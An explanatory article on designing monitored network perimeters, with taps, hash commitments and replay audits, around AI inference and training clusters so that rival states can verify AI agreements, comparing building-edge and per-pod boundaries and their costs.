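# Choosing the monitored perimeter around AI inference and training clusters when the verifier does not trust the operator

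## What a monitored perimeter is and whom it is meant to convince

A monitored perimeter is a boundary around a group of computers that data can cross only on links which an outside party monitors. Several groups of researchers proposed such perimeters in 2025 and 2026 as a way to verify agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) between rival states. If two such states agree to limit how they develop or use AI, each has to show that its declared data centres keep to the limits. The most direct proof would be its model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model), its code and its customers' data, but neither state will hand these over.

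Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that computing power is far easier to switch between permitted and forbidden uses than fissile material is. The same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next, and an inspector who counts them or walks past the racks cannot tell the difference.

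How closely the verifier has to look depends on the rules. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some that the United States and China might agree on. Developers would keep their models' written reasoning readable to human supervisors, report every model during and after training, deploy only models from an approved list, and refrain from blacklisted uses such as covert influence campaigns. An inspector can learn almost nothing about compliance with rules like these from the total number of operations a state uses for training. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, meaning each run of an input through a model, but asks readers whether that is too ambitious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND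 working paper, aims only to account for computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and accepts that smaller violations may go undetected.

All these designs are for agreements that states have yet to make. The binding AI rules that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues cite, including the European Union's AI Act and China's interim measures on generative AI, are not agreements between rivals. They also quote US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked in May 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development and responded by asking whether China would pause too. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from an Oxford research group, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue more generally that states that cannot detect defection will pass up deals they would otherwise want. They think a robust verification system could exist within a few years if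 key states made a serious effort to build one.

### Prover and verifier

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover operates the hardware and must show how it was used, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, the prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party.

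Cankaya designs for the worst case on both sides. The prover is a government that works with all its domestic companies and wants to break the rules in secret. The verifier is another such alliance and wants to use inspections to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. He assumes both have the best offensive cyber capabilities in the world. Under these assumptions, neither side can accept a chip made by the other or by a supplier the other might have infiltrated. In a treaty between two rivals, each state is both prover and verifier, so it must tolerate any intrusion it demands of the other.

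Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because the model and hardware look normal and only the content of the requests and answers reveals the problem. He argues that a system able to detect this would also detect an unapproved model or a secret training run, provided the verifier checks recorded traffic by repeating the computations that the operator says produced it.

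Against adversaries of this strength, perfect security looks both necessary and hopeless. Cankaya's way out is the covert adversary, a model that he takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary is willing to cheat, but only if it is unlikely to be caught. Write *p* for the probability of detection, *C* for the cost of getting caught and *G* for the expected gain from cheating. Deterrence holds when

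*p* × *C* > *G*.

If exposure would harm a state twenty times as much as cheating could benefit it, any detection probability above 5 per cent is enough to deter it. A covert attacker is exposed the first time it fails, whereas an openly hostile one can keep trying and must be repelled every time. The verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks and test random samples of the record instead of all of it.

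How reassuring this is depends on whether *p* and *C* are as high as they look. An attacker can build a replica of the verification system, rehearse in secret and attempt only what has worked reliably. Cankaya concedes this but replies that every attempt would still have to get through all the layers of defence at once. Deniability is a more awkward problem, because a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. A cheater who can plausibly blame a malfunction faces a much smaller *C*, but a verifier who treats every bug as a violation will soon wreck the agreement with false alarms.

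The gain *G* is no better known. Cankaya leaves open how large a secret training run, or how much secret inference, would matter strategically. The model also applies only to states that want to remain members in good standing, because a high probability of detection no longer restrains a state that has decided to leave.

### Three networks in one building

Where a perimeter can go depends on how data moves inside an AI data centre. Training and inference run on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built for the arithmetic of neural networks.

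Inference is the use of a finished model. A request arrives as text, and software splits it into tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The model processes the request and then produces its answer token by token. It stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far in a KV (key-value) cache, so that it does not repeat earlier work at each step. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so operators spread its weights over several, which is called model parallelism. The accelerators must then exchange activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, at every step.

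Training usually adds data parallelism, in which several copies of the model process different portions of the training data at the same time. Each copy computes a gradient, a list of the changes to each weight that would reduce the model's errors. The copies then combine their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, and each receives the result, so they all make the same update. The operator periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which training can resume.

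*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of data-centre network. North-south links connect the data centre with the outside world. The storage fabric and the compute fabric are both east-west networks, which connect the machines inside it.

| Network | In inference | In training |
|---|---|---|
| North-south links | Requests, answers, administrators' access | Training scripts, job scheduling, diagnostics |
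| Storage fabric | Model weights on their way to the accelerators | Training data, weights, checkpoints |
| Compute fabric | Activations, KV cache transfers | Gradients in all-reduce, activations |

The north-south links carry the least data, and it is the easiest for an auditor to interpret because it consists of prompts and answers. Cankaya's note on taps estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs serving a chatbot needs less than one gigabit per second for this traffic. The compute fabric carries orders of magnitude more data, and delays on it slow down the whole machine. Its traffic is raw arithmetic that means little without a record of the tokens behind it.

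The networks also differ in how far their traffic travels. In a data centre, accelerators sit in servers, servers in racks, and racks in pods, whose tightly linked accelerators can work as one machine. North-south traffic passes through every level on its way out, so all of it reaches a monitor at the edge of the building. East-west traffic can stay inside a rack or pod and never reach a monitor installed higher up.

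Real buildings don't fit this scheme neatly. Some operators run storage and ordinary administrative traffic through shared switches, while others keep them physically separate. A verifier who relies on the scheme has to trace the actual cables and make sure each path of interest has at least one monitor.

### Drawing the boundary

Harack and colleagues use the term "digital perimeter" for a physical or digital boundary, or a mixture of both, that data cannot cross without the verifier noticing. They describe four ways to build one:

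- An air gap cuts the data centre off from all remote communication. Couriers bring encrypted files in and out, and carry the decryption keys separately.
- Network verification puts special hardware on every link, which creates a checkable record of all traffic. Operators can nest such boundaries, with one around the building and others around the pods inside it, so that a smuggler would have to defeat at least two.
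- A cryptographic boundary encrypts everything that leaves with keys from both parties. Neither can then read the output without the other's consent.
- The fourth option combines network verification with the cryptographic boundary.

The 2026 proposals develop the second of these, network verification. An air gap is hard to reconcile with a commercial service that answers millions of requests, and joint encryption would let a rival state veto any answer.

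The argument for monitoring the boundary is that secret work is of little use to the prover until its results get out. A model trained in secret must still be moved out of the building or queried from outside, and either way something must cross the perimeter. Cankaya argues that a perfect record of north-south traffic would in principle make all other taps unnecessary, but in practice no record is perfect. Cankaya and colleagues state that monitoring the perimeter obstructs the export of results but does not directly prevent a covert workload. Harack and colleagues warn that a prover could hide data in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers that look like noise, and they conclude that a digital perimeter is not sufficient by itself for very high certainty.

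The argument also fails if data can cross the boundary unmonitored, for example through a hidden radio transmitter or a signal on the power line, so every version requires physical security. In Cankaya's system overview, the parties continuously watch who enters the data centre and what equipment each person handles. They guard the taps' cabling and the outer fence, and sensors raise an alarm if the servers emit suspicious radio or acoustic signals. Inspectors examine the simple optical parts at random intervals. Neither party ever trusts a processor that it did not make domestically, even after an inspection, so the design relies on securing the processors' surroundings. Harack and colleagues, by contrast, presume that inspectors have extensively verified the hardware inside the perimeter and shown it to be incapable of other communication.

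*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the inspection arrangements of START, the nuclear arms reduction treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a precedent for continuously monitoring perimeters and portals. It rates the equivalent for data centres as highly feasible within two years, but that rating is for monitoring chips that enter or leave through the doors. The paper mentions joint monitoring of network traffic only as something that may also be desirable.

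The size of the enclosed group is negotiable. For inference, it can be as small as a pod of a few hundred accelerators, but training requires a much larger perimeter or monitors on the internal networks.

### From declaration to replay

The parties need a procedure for turning the evidence from a perimeter into a verdict. Cankaya's two texts describe procedures that differ in detail but share a basic cycle of five steps. The cycle is easiest to follow using a single chatbot request as an example.

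1. Declare. The prover states which models, code and data it runs. It also keeps a manifest, a list that ties stretches of traffic to claims about them, for example that certain bytes contain the answer to a certain request.
2. Record. A network tap, a device that copies or intercepts the traffic on a link, captures whatever crosses the perimeter. The request and its answer go by in an unbroken stream together with file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' traffic. The tap does not single them out.
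3. Commit. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. Only the hashes go to the verifier. Each one is a commitment: it fixes the content of the record without revealing it, so the prover cannot substitute a different version later. The prover stores the data, computes the same hashes from its own copy and thereby confirms that the tap has sent out nothing else.
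4. Challenge. At some later time the verifier picks hashes at random. For each of them the prover enters the original data, the manifest entry and the technical settings of the computation into an auditing environment, an isolated cluster from which only an agreed verdict leaves.
5. Replay. Computers in the auditing environment check the data against the hash, run the declared computation again and compare the output with the recorded one. Software then examines whether the workload was permitted, which covers both the model and the use that somebody made of it.

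A prover that cannot supply data matching a challenged hash has clearly failed the check. A replay that yields a different answer is harder to interpret, because either a false declaration or a technical fault could cause it.

The design deliberately separates recording from judging. A tap sits inside the prover's building and handles its secrets, so it should be too simple to hack or to hide anything in. Cankaya wants fixed circuits that compute hashes and never interpret content. The judging is more complicated and happens later, on a small sample, in a place both parties can guard closely. Judging later also helps the verifier because, as long as the prover keeps the data, auditors can recheck old records with better software. A prover who cheats therefore has to guess what future software will detect.

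Because of the same delay, the cycle detects violations but does not stop them. A forbidden answer reaches its recipient long before anybody challenges the hash. The prover also has to store everything the tap has hashed for as long as the agreement requires, and the verifier cannot tell data lost through carelessness from evidence destroyed on purpose.

### How the proposals developed

The idea developed over roughly a year, as proposals moved the monitor outward. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of verification. One relied on security features built into AI chips, two on external devices (network taps, and analogue sensors that measure quantities such as power use), and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence). The taps would intercept the data that accelerators exchange with each other (east-west traffic)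 and look for discrepancies with declared uses. Both parties would vet the devices. Baker and colleagues judged that it would probably remain possible to circumvent the layers on and around the chips until research had made substantial progress.

Harack and colleagues, writing in the same month, considered commitments on the traffic between all devices in a data centre but found them impractical because of the volume of traffic inside a pod. They suggested recording only what enters and leaves key enclosures, such as pods or the whole building. They left for others the questions of how large a pod could become while remaining governable, and whether two independently designed systems, neither of them trusted by both parties, could compute the same commitments and check each other.

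Later work took up both questions. Cankaya and colleagues, who say they build directly on the tap layer and the digital perimeters, moved the monitor to the north-south uplink of the whole data centre. They specified a "Secure Gateway Device" that needs no processor trusted by both sides. Cankaya's system overview then made the device part of a complete procedure and let the parties negotiate how much hardware each perimeter encloses. Harack and colleagues had proposed running the checks in a jointly controlled data centre on neutral ground, but Cankaya prefers an auditing environment inside the prover's own facility, so that confidential data never leaves it, even in encrypted form. He acknowledges that every monitored site then needs its own auditing environment, and that each is another place where secrets could leak to the verifier.

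These are designs at different stages of detail, and some of their parts are in daily use elsewhere. The German stock exchange, for instance, records trading traffic in Frankfurt with 60 commercial devices that tap links and timestamp the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues state that the complete gateway still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They do point to other teams' hardware that has rewritten packet headers at such speeds. The system overview is a draft that its author published so that experts could correct it.

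### Data centres that nobody declared

A monitored perimeter covers only buildings that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims. The first is that declared computations really produced the declared models and outputs. The second is that those models, data and code have the properties the rules require, and the third is that known data centres do no undeclared work. Taps, commitments and replay bear on these three claims. The fourth is that the prover has no hidden data centres and no large collection of chips scattered over many sites. A perimeter provides no evidence for this claim, and Cankaya and colleagues place it entirely outside the scope of their device.

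The gap matters because a rational cheater will cheat where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues infer that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part. Perimeters that make cheating in declared data centres very risky also make a secret site more attractive by comparison, and spending money on better taps does not change that.

Other methods have to cover hidden sites. Baker and colleagues want each of their six layers to include a mechanism for finding such sites. Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff could help with this claim and the other three, and satellite images could supplement the layers. Harack and colleagues add the electricity grid as a source of evidence. Even coarse data on power consumption can help reveal an undisclosed data centre, and a verifier could compare the prover's declarations with its own estimates of where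 the power goes. But states guard detailed maps of their grids, and the comparison might lead each side to reveal more than it intended about its infrastructure or its intelligence.

Large clusters are easier for the verifier to find, because thousands of accelerators need a great deal of power and a traceable supply of chips. But Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a state could divide forbidden work among sites that are each small enough to escape notice, and the verifier of an agreement would have to find and monitor small data centres too.

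## Inference: one perimeter at the building's edge or many around pods

Cankaya's note on taps divides a prover's attempt to run a forbidden job on declared accelerators into three stages: getting instructions into the data centre, running the job without leaving a trace in anything the verifier monitors, and getting the result out. If every link to the outside passes through a tap, the first and last stages take place under observation. A single secret job then risks detection twice, while a secret chatbot service would risk it with every question and every answer.

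This reasoning suits inference particularly well, because the prompts and answers crossing the boundary also show what the work is for. An auditor can test whether the record is complete by replaying the recorded prompts through the declared model to get the answers that should have left the building. Any other outgoing data needs another explanation. Cankaya applies the same test to administrators' sessions and diagnostic reports, since much of their content follows from recorded commands and the declared state of the machines.

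A monitor at the boundary also works regardless of how the operator wires the interior. Chip makers are joining more and more accelerators inside a single rack with copper cable, which a simple optical splitter cannot tap. Google's pods use optical links that leave little spare light for a tap. Neither affects a tap on the fibres that leave the building. The complexity of the internet beyond the building doesn't matter either, because the tap sits upstream of it, on a small number of uplinks.

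The argument for the outer boundary is weak on inputs. Users send free text, pictures and files, so a prover can hide instructions in what looks like an ordinary request. Cankaya and colleagues do not try to limit hidden data entering the data centre. The argument therefore rests on the difficulty of getting results out, which depends on how large the results are and how much unexplained data the verifier tolerates.

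Some secret work also produces little or no traffic at the edge. If a program queries a model in the same building, neither the queries nor the answers cross the boundary, and only the end product has to leave. The prover may also have stored a model and a list of jobs in the building before recording began. To rule this out, the verifier has to establish what the machines contain at the start. Cankaya's system overview suggests filling all memory with random data, then testing samples of it, which he expects to take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives.

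Even honest traffic is hard to explain completely. Cankaya notes that much of the traffic on these links, even at a server, has nothing to do with inference or training, and he asks how feasible it would be to require that recorded inputs account for all outgoing data. Replaying those inputs cannot reproduce a temperature reading, for instance. A prover could hide information in such data, so the parties would need rules restricting it.

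### One request and its commitment

The monitor has to be placed where chatbot requests and answers are unencrypted. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator's long-distance network carries each encrypted request to a router at the edge of the data centre, and a gateway inside the building decrypts it. The request then passes through the monitor, called the Secure Gateway Device, before it reaches the internal network that distributes requests to the servers. The device overwrites the parts of the packet headers that could carry hidden data, hashes the contents and forwards the request. The answer takes the same route in reverse, so it passes through the device before the operator encrypts it.

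The decrypting gateway is therefore inside the building but outside the monitored perimeter. This does no harm as long as the accelerators can reach the gateway only through the monitoring device, because any secret they produce must then pass the device before the gateway can forward it.

Two of the proposals differ on whether a monitor at the very edge would receive readable traffic. In a note on taps, Cankaya assumes that operators usually remove the internet's standard encryption at sites closer to users, so traffic is often already plaintext when it reaches the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues write that modern operators encrypt all traffic between their own sites, so their proposal places the device behind the point of decryption. The difference matters little for the commitment, because a hash of encrypted data binds the prover just as firmly, provided the prover keeps the keys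 and later supplies them to the auditing environment.

Encryption becomes an obstacle if the operator never holds the keys. Trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor, can manage keys so that even the server's owner cannot extract them. Security rules for AI developers may also call for more encryption inside data centres. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people planned verification technology. The participants found possible conflicts between network taps and the encryption requirements of Security Level 5, a standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, and discussed ways around them.

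In Cankaya's system overview, the tap reads only the parts of a packet that mark where it begins and specify how the network should deliver it. The tap hashes packets in groups of a fixed size, regardless of their contents. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. One user receives an answer of 120 tokens, and then a second user receives an answer of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The next hash covers the other 40 tokens and whatever follows them. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover has to submit both prompts, both answers and a note of which tokens belong to which group.

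The parties must agree on the size of these groups in advance. With a hash for every packet, auditors need to replay only a few tokens per challenge, but the verifier has to store an enormous number of hashes. A single hash for a month's traffic would take up almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computation. Very small groups also endanger the prover's secrets, a danger that groups of a hundred packets remove. If each hash covered one token in an otherwise predictable message, the verifier could hash the message with each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and see which hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one chip as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month.

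In Cankaya's note on taps, the tap attaches a timestamp to each hash. His system overview drops the timestamp because its last digits could carry a hidden message to the verifier. Instead, the prover and the verifier each record when a hash reaches them. A splitter divides the light in the fibre that carries the hashes, so the prover can see and check exactly what the verifier receives.

At this point the commitment is complete, but the verifier holds only a long list of unlabeled hashes. Without labels, it could only challenge stretches of traffic long enough to be sure of containing a complete item. Cankaya therefore lets the prover publish a coarse version of its manifest, which might label one range of hashes as an answer and the next as a download. The prover keeps the detailed version, with the tokens and any supporting measurements, until the auditing environment needs it. The verifier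 does not have to trust the labels, since the auditing environment checks them against the data.

A simplified version of this scheme, called "Glass Perimeter" after the glass fibre that separates the two parties' electronics, puts the monitor at the edge of the building. A splitter copies each outgoing file, typically one complete answer, to the verifier's computer, which hashes it as a unit. The verifier can then ask for a particular answer without going through a manifest. But the computer has to recognise where each answer begins and ends, which takes more complicated equipment than Cankaya wants to put next to a prover's secrets. The simplified version also leaves out the active warden, the inline device that re-times packets and rewrites their headers. A splitter only copies light, so any signal hidden in the timing of the packets would pass through. The Glass Perimeter is best understood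 as an introduction to Cankaya's design, not a competitor to it.

### How much traffic a perimeter has to record

Whether a tap can keep up depends on how much data inference sends across the boundary. Cankaya works this out for a commercially available unit of 32 servers with 256 GPUs, and takes the speed from figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published about its own service. DeepSeek divides the work between two kinds of server. Some read the prompts and fill the KV cache, a stage called prefill. Others generate the answers, which is called decoding. A decoding server produced about 14,800 tokens per second on average. Cankaya keeps DeepSeek's ratio between the two kinds and assigns 6 of the 32 servers to prefill and 26 to decoding:

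26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 tokens per second.

The text of a token takes up only a few bytes, but chatbots stream their answers in small pieces, and each piece comes wrapped in a standard message with an identification number, the time and the name of the model. Cankaya counts 228 characters in a message that delivers the single word "Hello", and rounds up to 250 bytes:

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second.

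Prompts add little traffic because each arrives in one piece, with little overhead. The six prefill servers take in about 1.8 megabytes per second, roughly 2 per cent of the outgoing volume. An ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second network card could monitor the whole unit using less than 10 per cent of its capacity.

A site with 200,000 GPUs contains about 780 such units, which together send out about 600 gigabits per second. DeepSeek measured the speed of its servers, and the size of the message follows from a published format, but the rest of the estimate is extrapolation. Cankaya describes the result as the minimum traffic at maximum use, and says a data centre may exchange much larger volumes for less critical purposes. He had no measurements of the traffic that crosses the edge of an AI data centre.

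He deals with this uncertainty by multiplying the estimate by a hundred. The taps then have to process 60 terabits per second. Each tap uses an FPGA (a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture), and a mid-range FPGA can parse and hash 400 gigabits per second using less than a quarter of its logic. The site needs about 150 of them. It also needs about 300 transceivers, the components that convert light into electrical signals and back, because an inline device needs one on each side:

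150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000.

For comparison, Cankaya uses Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built from 200,000 GPUs in units of this type. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $9.3 billion. The parts for the taps would cost roughly 0.01 per cent of that.

The 10-gigabit card would also suffice for a unit that generated only images. Cankaya ran a fast image generator on the same type of GPU and found that it produced about 300 times as much data per hour as a language model. But the wrapping around streamed text already makes it about sixty times larger, if a token has four characters on average. The image unit would therefore send out about five times as much data as the chatbot in the example, or 4 gigabits per second. Compression would reduce the volume further. These figures do not cover video, so a site that mainly generates video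 would need its own measurement.

### What the 0.01 per cent leaves out

The comparison is between the cost of the taps' parts alone and the full price of a data centre, including land, power supply and cooling. Cankaya says his figure excludes the physical security needed to stop anyone from routing cables around the taps. It also excludes installation, maintenance and the auditing environment. The calculation shows that bandwidth is no obstacle to a perimeter at the building's edge, but not what such a perimeter would cost to run. Guards and inspections may well be the larger expense.

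The estimate also excludes the prover's archive of hashed traffic, whose cost grows with the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate this cost for a site of 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with each token in a separate 200-byte message. A year of output fills about 1,260 petabytes. At €500 per 28-terabyte drive, the drives cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. A site as large as Colossus 1 would need twice as many drives. Even in this favourable case, one year of records costs about fifty times as much as the taps.

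The hundredfold safety margin on the traffic estimate is practical for taps but not for archives. If real traffic were a hundred times the estimate and the prover had to keep all of it, a year's worth of drives for 200,000 GPUs would cost about €4.5 billion at the same price, nearly half as much as the site itself.

The prover can reduce the volume by compressing the data, bundling many tokens into one message, or storing only the tokens and reconstructing the repetitive wrapping when challenged. Cankaya and colleagues expect such measures to cut the storage for chatbot traffic by several orders of magnitude. It is less certain that they would help with the rest of the traffic, which has not been measured. If it consists mostly of copies of files that the prover keeps anyway, the extra storage could be small. If it consists of data that the prover would otherwise delete, the parties would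 have to shorten the retention period or limit what may cross the boundary. Finding out which is the case would require measuring the traffic of a working AI data centre, which Cankaya lists as an open research question in his system overview.

### Taps already in use

Organisations outside AI already record network traffic at these speeds, often against the wishes of someone whose traffic they record. Stock exchanges are the best-known case. European financial rules require trading firms and exchanges to keep accurately timed evidence, and some traders have good reason to hide what they do. Cankaya and colleagues cite an American firm that had to pay $2.8 million in 2013 for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to mislead other traders. They also list devices sold in this market that capture between 10 and 400 gigabits per second, including one that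 times packets to within 100 trillionths of a second and stores 60 terabytes of evidence.

Classified networks provide a different precedent, for hardware that has to withstand foreign intelligence services. The German company Infodas makes a network card around an FPGA and configures the chip in a secure facility after the factory has delivered it, so someone who tampers with the chip during manufacture does not know what circuit it will later contain. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO information classified up to SECRET. Telephone and internet companies also install taps so that the police can carry out lawful interception. Cankaya mentions one such product in use at roughly 100 American providers.

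None of these cases involves two owners who each suspect the other of sabotage. An exchange chooses its own taps, and a trader who disputes the record can go to court. The German government trusts the card because a German company makes it under German supervision, and a rival state would distrust it for the same reason. Cankaya goes too far when he writes that capture by mutually distrustful parties already exists and works. The precedents support the claim that taps can record fast links reliably, but they provide little evidence about whether rivals could agree on a tap.

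They also fall short on how long records are kept. Until May 2026, a US rule required federal agencies to keep full recordings of network traffic for only 72 hours, and only at the highest of its four logging levels. The US government has since replaced it with a more selective rule. An agreement between countries might require records going back years.

Some of the components do not yet exist as products. Cankaya knows of no commercial device that hashes traffic at full speed on an FPGA, although he considers the research problem mostly solved. Nobody has built an active warden into the fixed circuits of an FPGA. The most advanced active warden he knows of is a commercial network switch that researchers at Rice University reprogrammed.

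Small experiments could begin with off-the-shelf equipment. Cankaya and colleagues think that one inference server, one FPGA-based gateway and one server for checking would represent a larger installation fairly well. Participants at the Berkeley workshop were still deciding on plans for such demonstrations. According to Cankaya, one choice they discussed was between programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, and custom FPGA designs, which are more secure.

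### The edge and the pod compared

The calculations above apply whether the perimeter surrounds the whole site or each unit of 256 GPUs. The total chatbot traffic is the same in both cases, but the amount the prover can do inside a single perimeter differs.

| For a site of 200,000 GPUs | One perimeter at the edge | A perimeter around each unit of 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of perimeters | 1 | About 780 |
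| Chatbot traffic across each | About 600 Gb/s | About 0.77 Gb/s |
| Traffic that stays out of the record | Everything between machines in the building | Everything within a unit |
| What a record can be traced to | The site | The unit that did the work |

A perimeter at the building's edge is easier to guard because there are few links to tap, and the fence, doors and walls already form most of the boundary. The operator can also rearrange its servers and internal networks without asking the verifier. However, the verifier cannot see what happens inside. A record from the edge proves that a certain answer left the site, but not which of the 200,000 GPUs produced it or what the others were doing at the time.

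The smallest inference perimeter in Cankaya's system overview is a pod of a few hundred accelerators. The pod has to contain all the chips that serve one copy of a model, so that the heavy traffic between them never reaches a tap. This traffic consists of activations and the KV cache that prefill servers send to decoding servers. A pod of 256 GPUs is realistic for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, since DeepSeek reported using 4 servers for prefill and 18 for decoding, or 176 GPUs in total. A developer with a much larger model might need a larger pod.

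Smaller perimeters give the verifier more detailed information. Each record belongs to a known group of chips, so an auditor can compare the tokens a unit sent out with the number it could have produced. If 1 per cent of a site's capacity is unexplained and the only perimeter is at the building's edge, the missing capacity could be a block of 2,000 GPUs working together. Spread evenly over 780 isolated units, it amounts to two or three GPUs in each, and GPUs in different units cannot exchange data without crossing a tap. A prover could still set aside whole units for secret work, but those units would show conspicuously little output.

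Monitoring the boundary around each pod also captures traffic that a monitor at the building's edge would miss. If a program in one pod queries a model in another, the queries must pass two taps. Gradients must also pass the taps if the prover tries to train a model across several pods, as must model weights that a pod fetches from elsewhere in the building.

Storage traffic is the main technical difficulty with small perimeters. Traffic between the accelerators and the storage servers stays inside a perimeter at the building's edge and needs no tap, but it crosses a pod's perimeter unless the storage is inside the pod as well. Cankaya estimates that a tap would need to handle about 3 terabits per second to record all the storage traffic of one unit, roughly four thousand times the 0.77 gigabits per second of prompts and answers. An operator could avoid most of this traffic by keeping a copy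 of the weights inside each perimeter if it serves the same model for weeks, but not if it changes models often or saves KV caches in shared storage for later use.

If the parties could keep storage inside, the cost of taps would hardly affect the choice of perimeter. Cankaya estimates that the hardware for a simple tap costs less than $10,000. At $10,000 each, 780 taps would cost $7.8 million, or 0.08 per cent of the cost of Colossus 1. Physical security is a greater burden, because the verifier must ensure that no unrecorded cable connects neighbouring pods in a building full of cables that the prover maintains. A second perimeter at the building's edge, as in Harack and colleagues' nested design, would ease this problem somewhat.

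Perimeters around pods are better for reliability because they limit how much of the service an inline tap can interrupt when it fails. Cankaya values the output of one unit at $100,000 a day, although the speed in his bandwidth example implies nearer $67,000. A failure at a pod's boundary would cost the operator at most that much per day. A fault that shut down the site's entire edge would cost around $50 million a day, so an edge gateway would need ample spare equipment.

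The operator also loses flexibility when it isolates its pods. A busy pod can use an idle pod's accelerators only by passing it complete requests through the monitored links. If a model outgrows its pod, the parties have to redraw the boundary. When the parties negotiate the size of the unit, as Cankaya envisages, the verifier will probably want the smallest one that can serve the model, and the prover will ask for room to grow.

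The idea of a small, closed group of chips is older than the proposals for taps. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* traces it to 2024 work by Kulp and colleagues, who used the term "Fixed Set" for a small number of tightly connected chips that an operator cannot easily link to others.

In practice the two arrangements may be more alike than the comparison suggests. Cankaya and colleagues draw their gateway as a single device at the edge of the data centre, but they expect it to be distributed, perhaps with one device per pod, much as Google handles its own internet traffic with many smaller processors. To rewrite packet headers without breaking connections, the gateway has to store the original values for every open connection, and a single device for a whole site would need a great deal of fast memory. They envisage using software for this work, whereas Cankaya's system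 overview calls for taps that nobody can reprogram, and the two designs still have to be reconciled.

Putting a device at every pod gives the advantages of small perimeters only if the parties also cut or monitor the links between pods. Cankaya and colleagues distribute the gateway to save memory, and their devices sit on the north-south links. The fast networks between pods could remain behind those devices, unmonitored. The verifier would then have hundreds of devices but only one perimeter, around everything those networks connect.

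The word "pod" also covers very different sizes. When Cankaya recommends pods for inference, he means groups of a few hundred accelerators. The paper on the gateway mentions pods with thousands of TPUs, Google's own accelerators, and Cankaya's note on taps puts the largest at more than 9,000. If the verifier monitored only the links between pods of that size, a developer could complete a frontier training run inside one pod without any traffic between its accelerators passing a tap.

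## Training: a larger perimeter or taps on the internal networks

A perimeter around a few hundred accelerators suits inference because each copy of the model runs independently. Pods that train a model together have to combine their gradients after every step, and this exchange crosses every pod's boundary.

A simple example shows how much data is involved. Its numbers are arithmetic, not measurements. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the operator stores each gradient value as a 16-bit number. One copy of the gradients then takes up

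10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 terabits.

At 1 gigabit per second, slightly more than a 256-GPU unit needs for its chatbot traffic, sending this copy takes about 4.4 hours. The fast links between such units can together carry about 102 terabits per second in each direction, which cuts the time to about 0.16 seconds. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) states that a frontier run involves millions of steps. A million exchanges would take about 500 years at 1 gigabit per second and less than two days over the fast links.

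In real systems, an all-reduce moves more than one copy of the gradients, and developers can compress the gradients or exchange them less often. Those savings matter most to proposals that would cap the traffic between pods, such as *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Even with them, a pod that contributes to a larger run still has to send its results to other pods, so it isn't self-contained.

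Cankaya's system overview names two remedies. The parties can enlarge the perimeter until it contains the whole training run, or they can put taps on the internal networks.

### One perimeter around the whole cluster

If the perimeter is large enough, the gradients never cross it. Cankaya expects that it may have to enclose the entire cluster used in a run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, so a perimeter for that run would have enclosed 64 units of 256 GPUs.

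The verifier then needs only north-south taps, which is the arrangement Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for. The taps would record the usual scripts, commands and diagnostic reports, as well as any training data that arrives from elsewhere and any finished model that leaves.

Taps at the perimeter don't capture the traffic inside it. If the storage servers are also inside, that traffic includes the checkpoints and the data that the accelerators read during training. A cluster that trains only the declared model looks the same from outside as one that also trains a second model, until somebody exports or queries the second model. The verifier can ask for checkpoints and replay parts of the declared run, but a successful replay doesn't prove that the cluster did nothing else.

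When a developer trains one model in several data centres, gradients travel between the sites, so the parties also have to tap the connecting cables or bring them inside the perimeter. These cables may cross land that neither party guards.

A training perimeter of this size is also a poor place for inference, because the verifier could not trace an answer to a small group of chips. The parties would probably have to divide the hardware into training clusters and inference pods, and agree on a procedure for moving machines between the two.

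### Sampling the compute fabric

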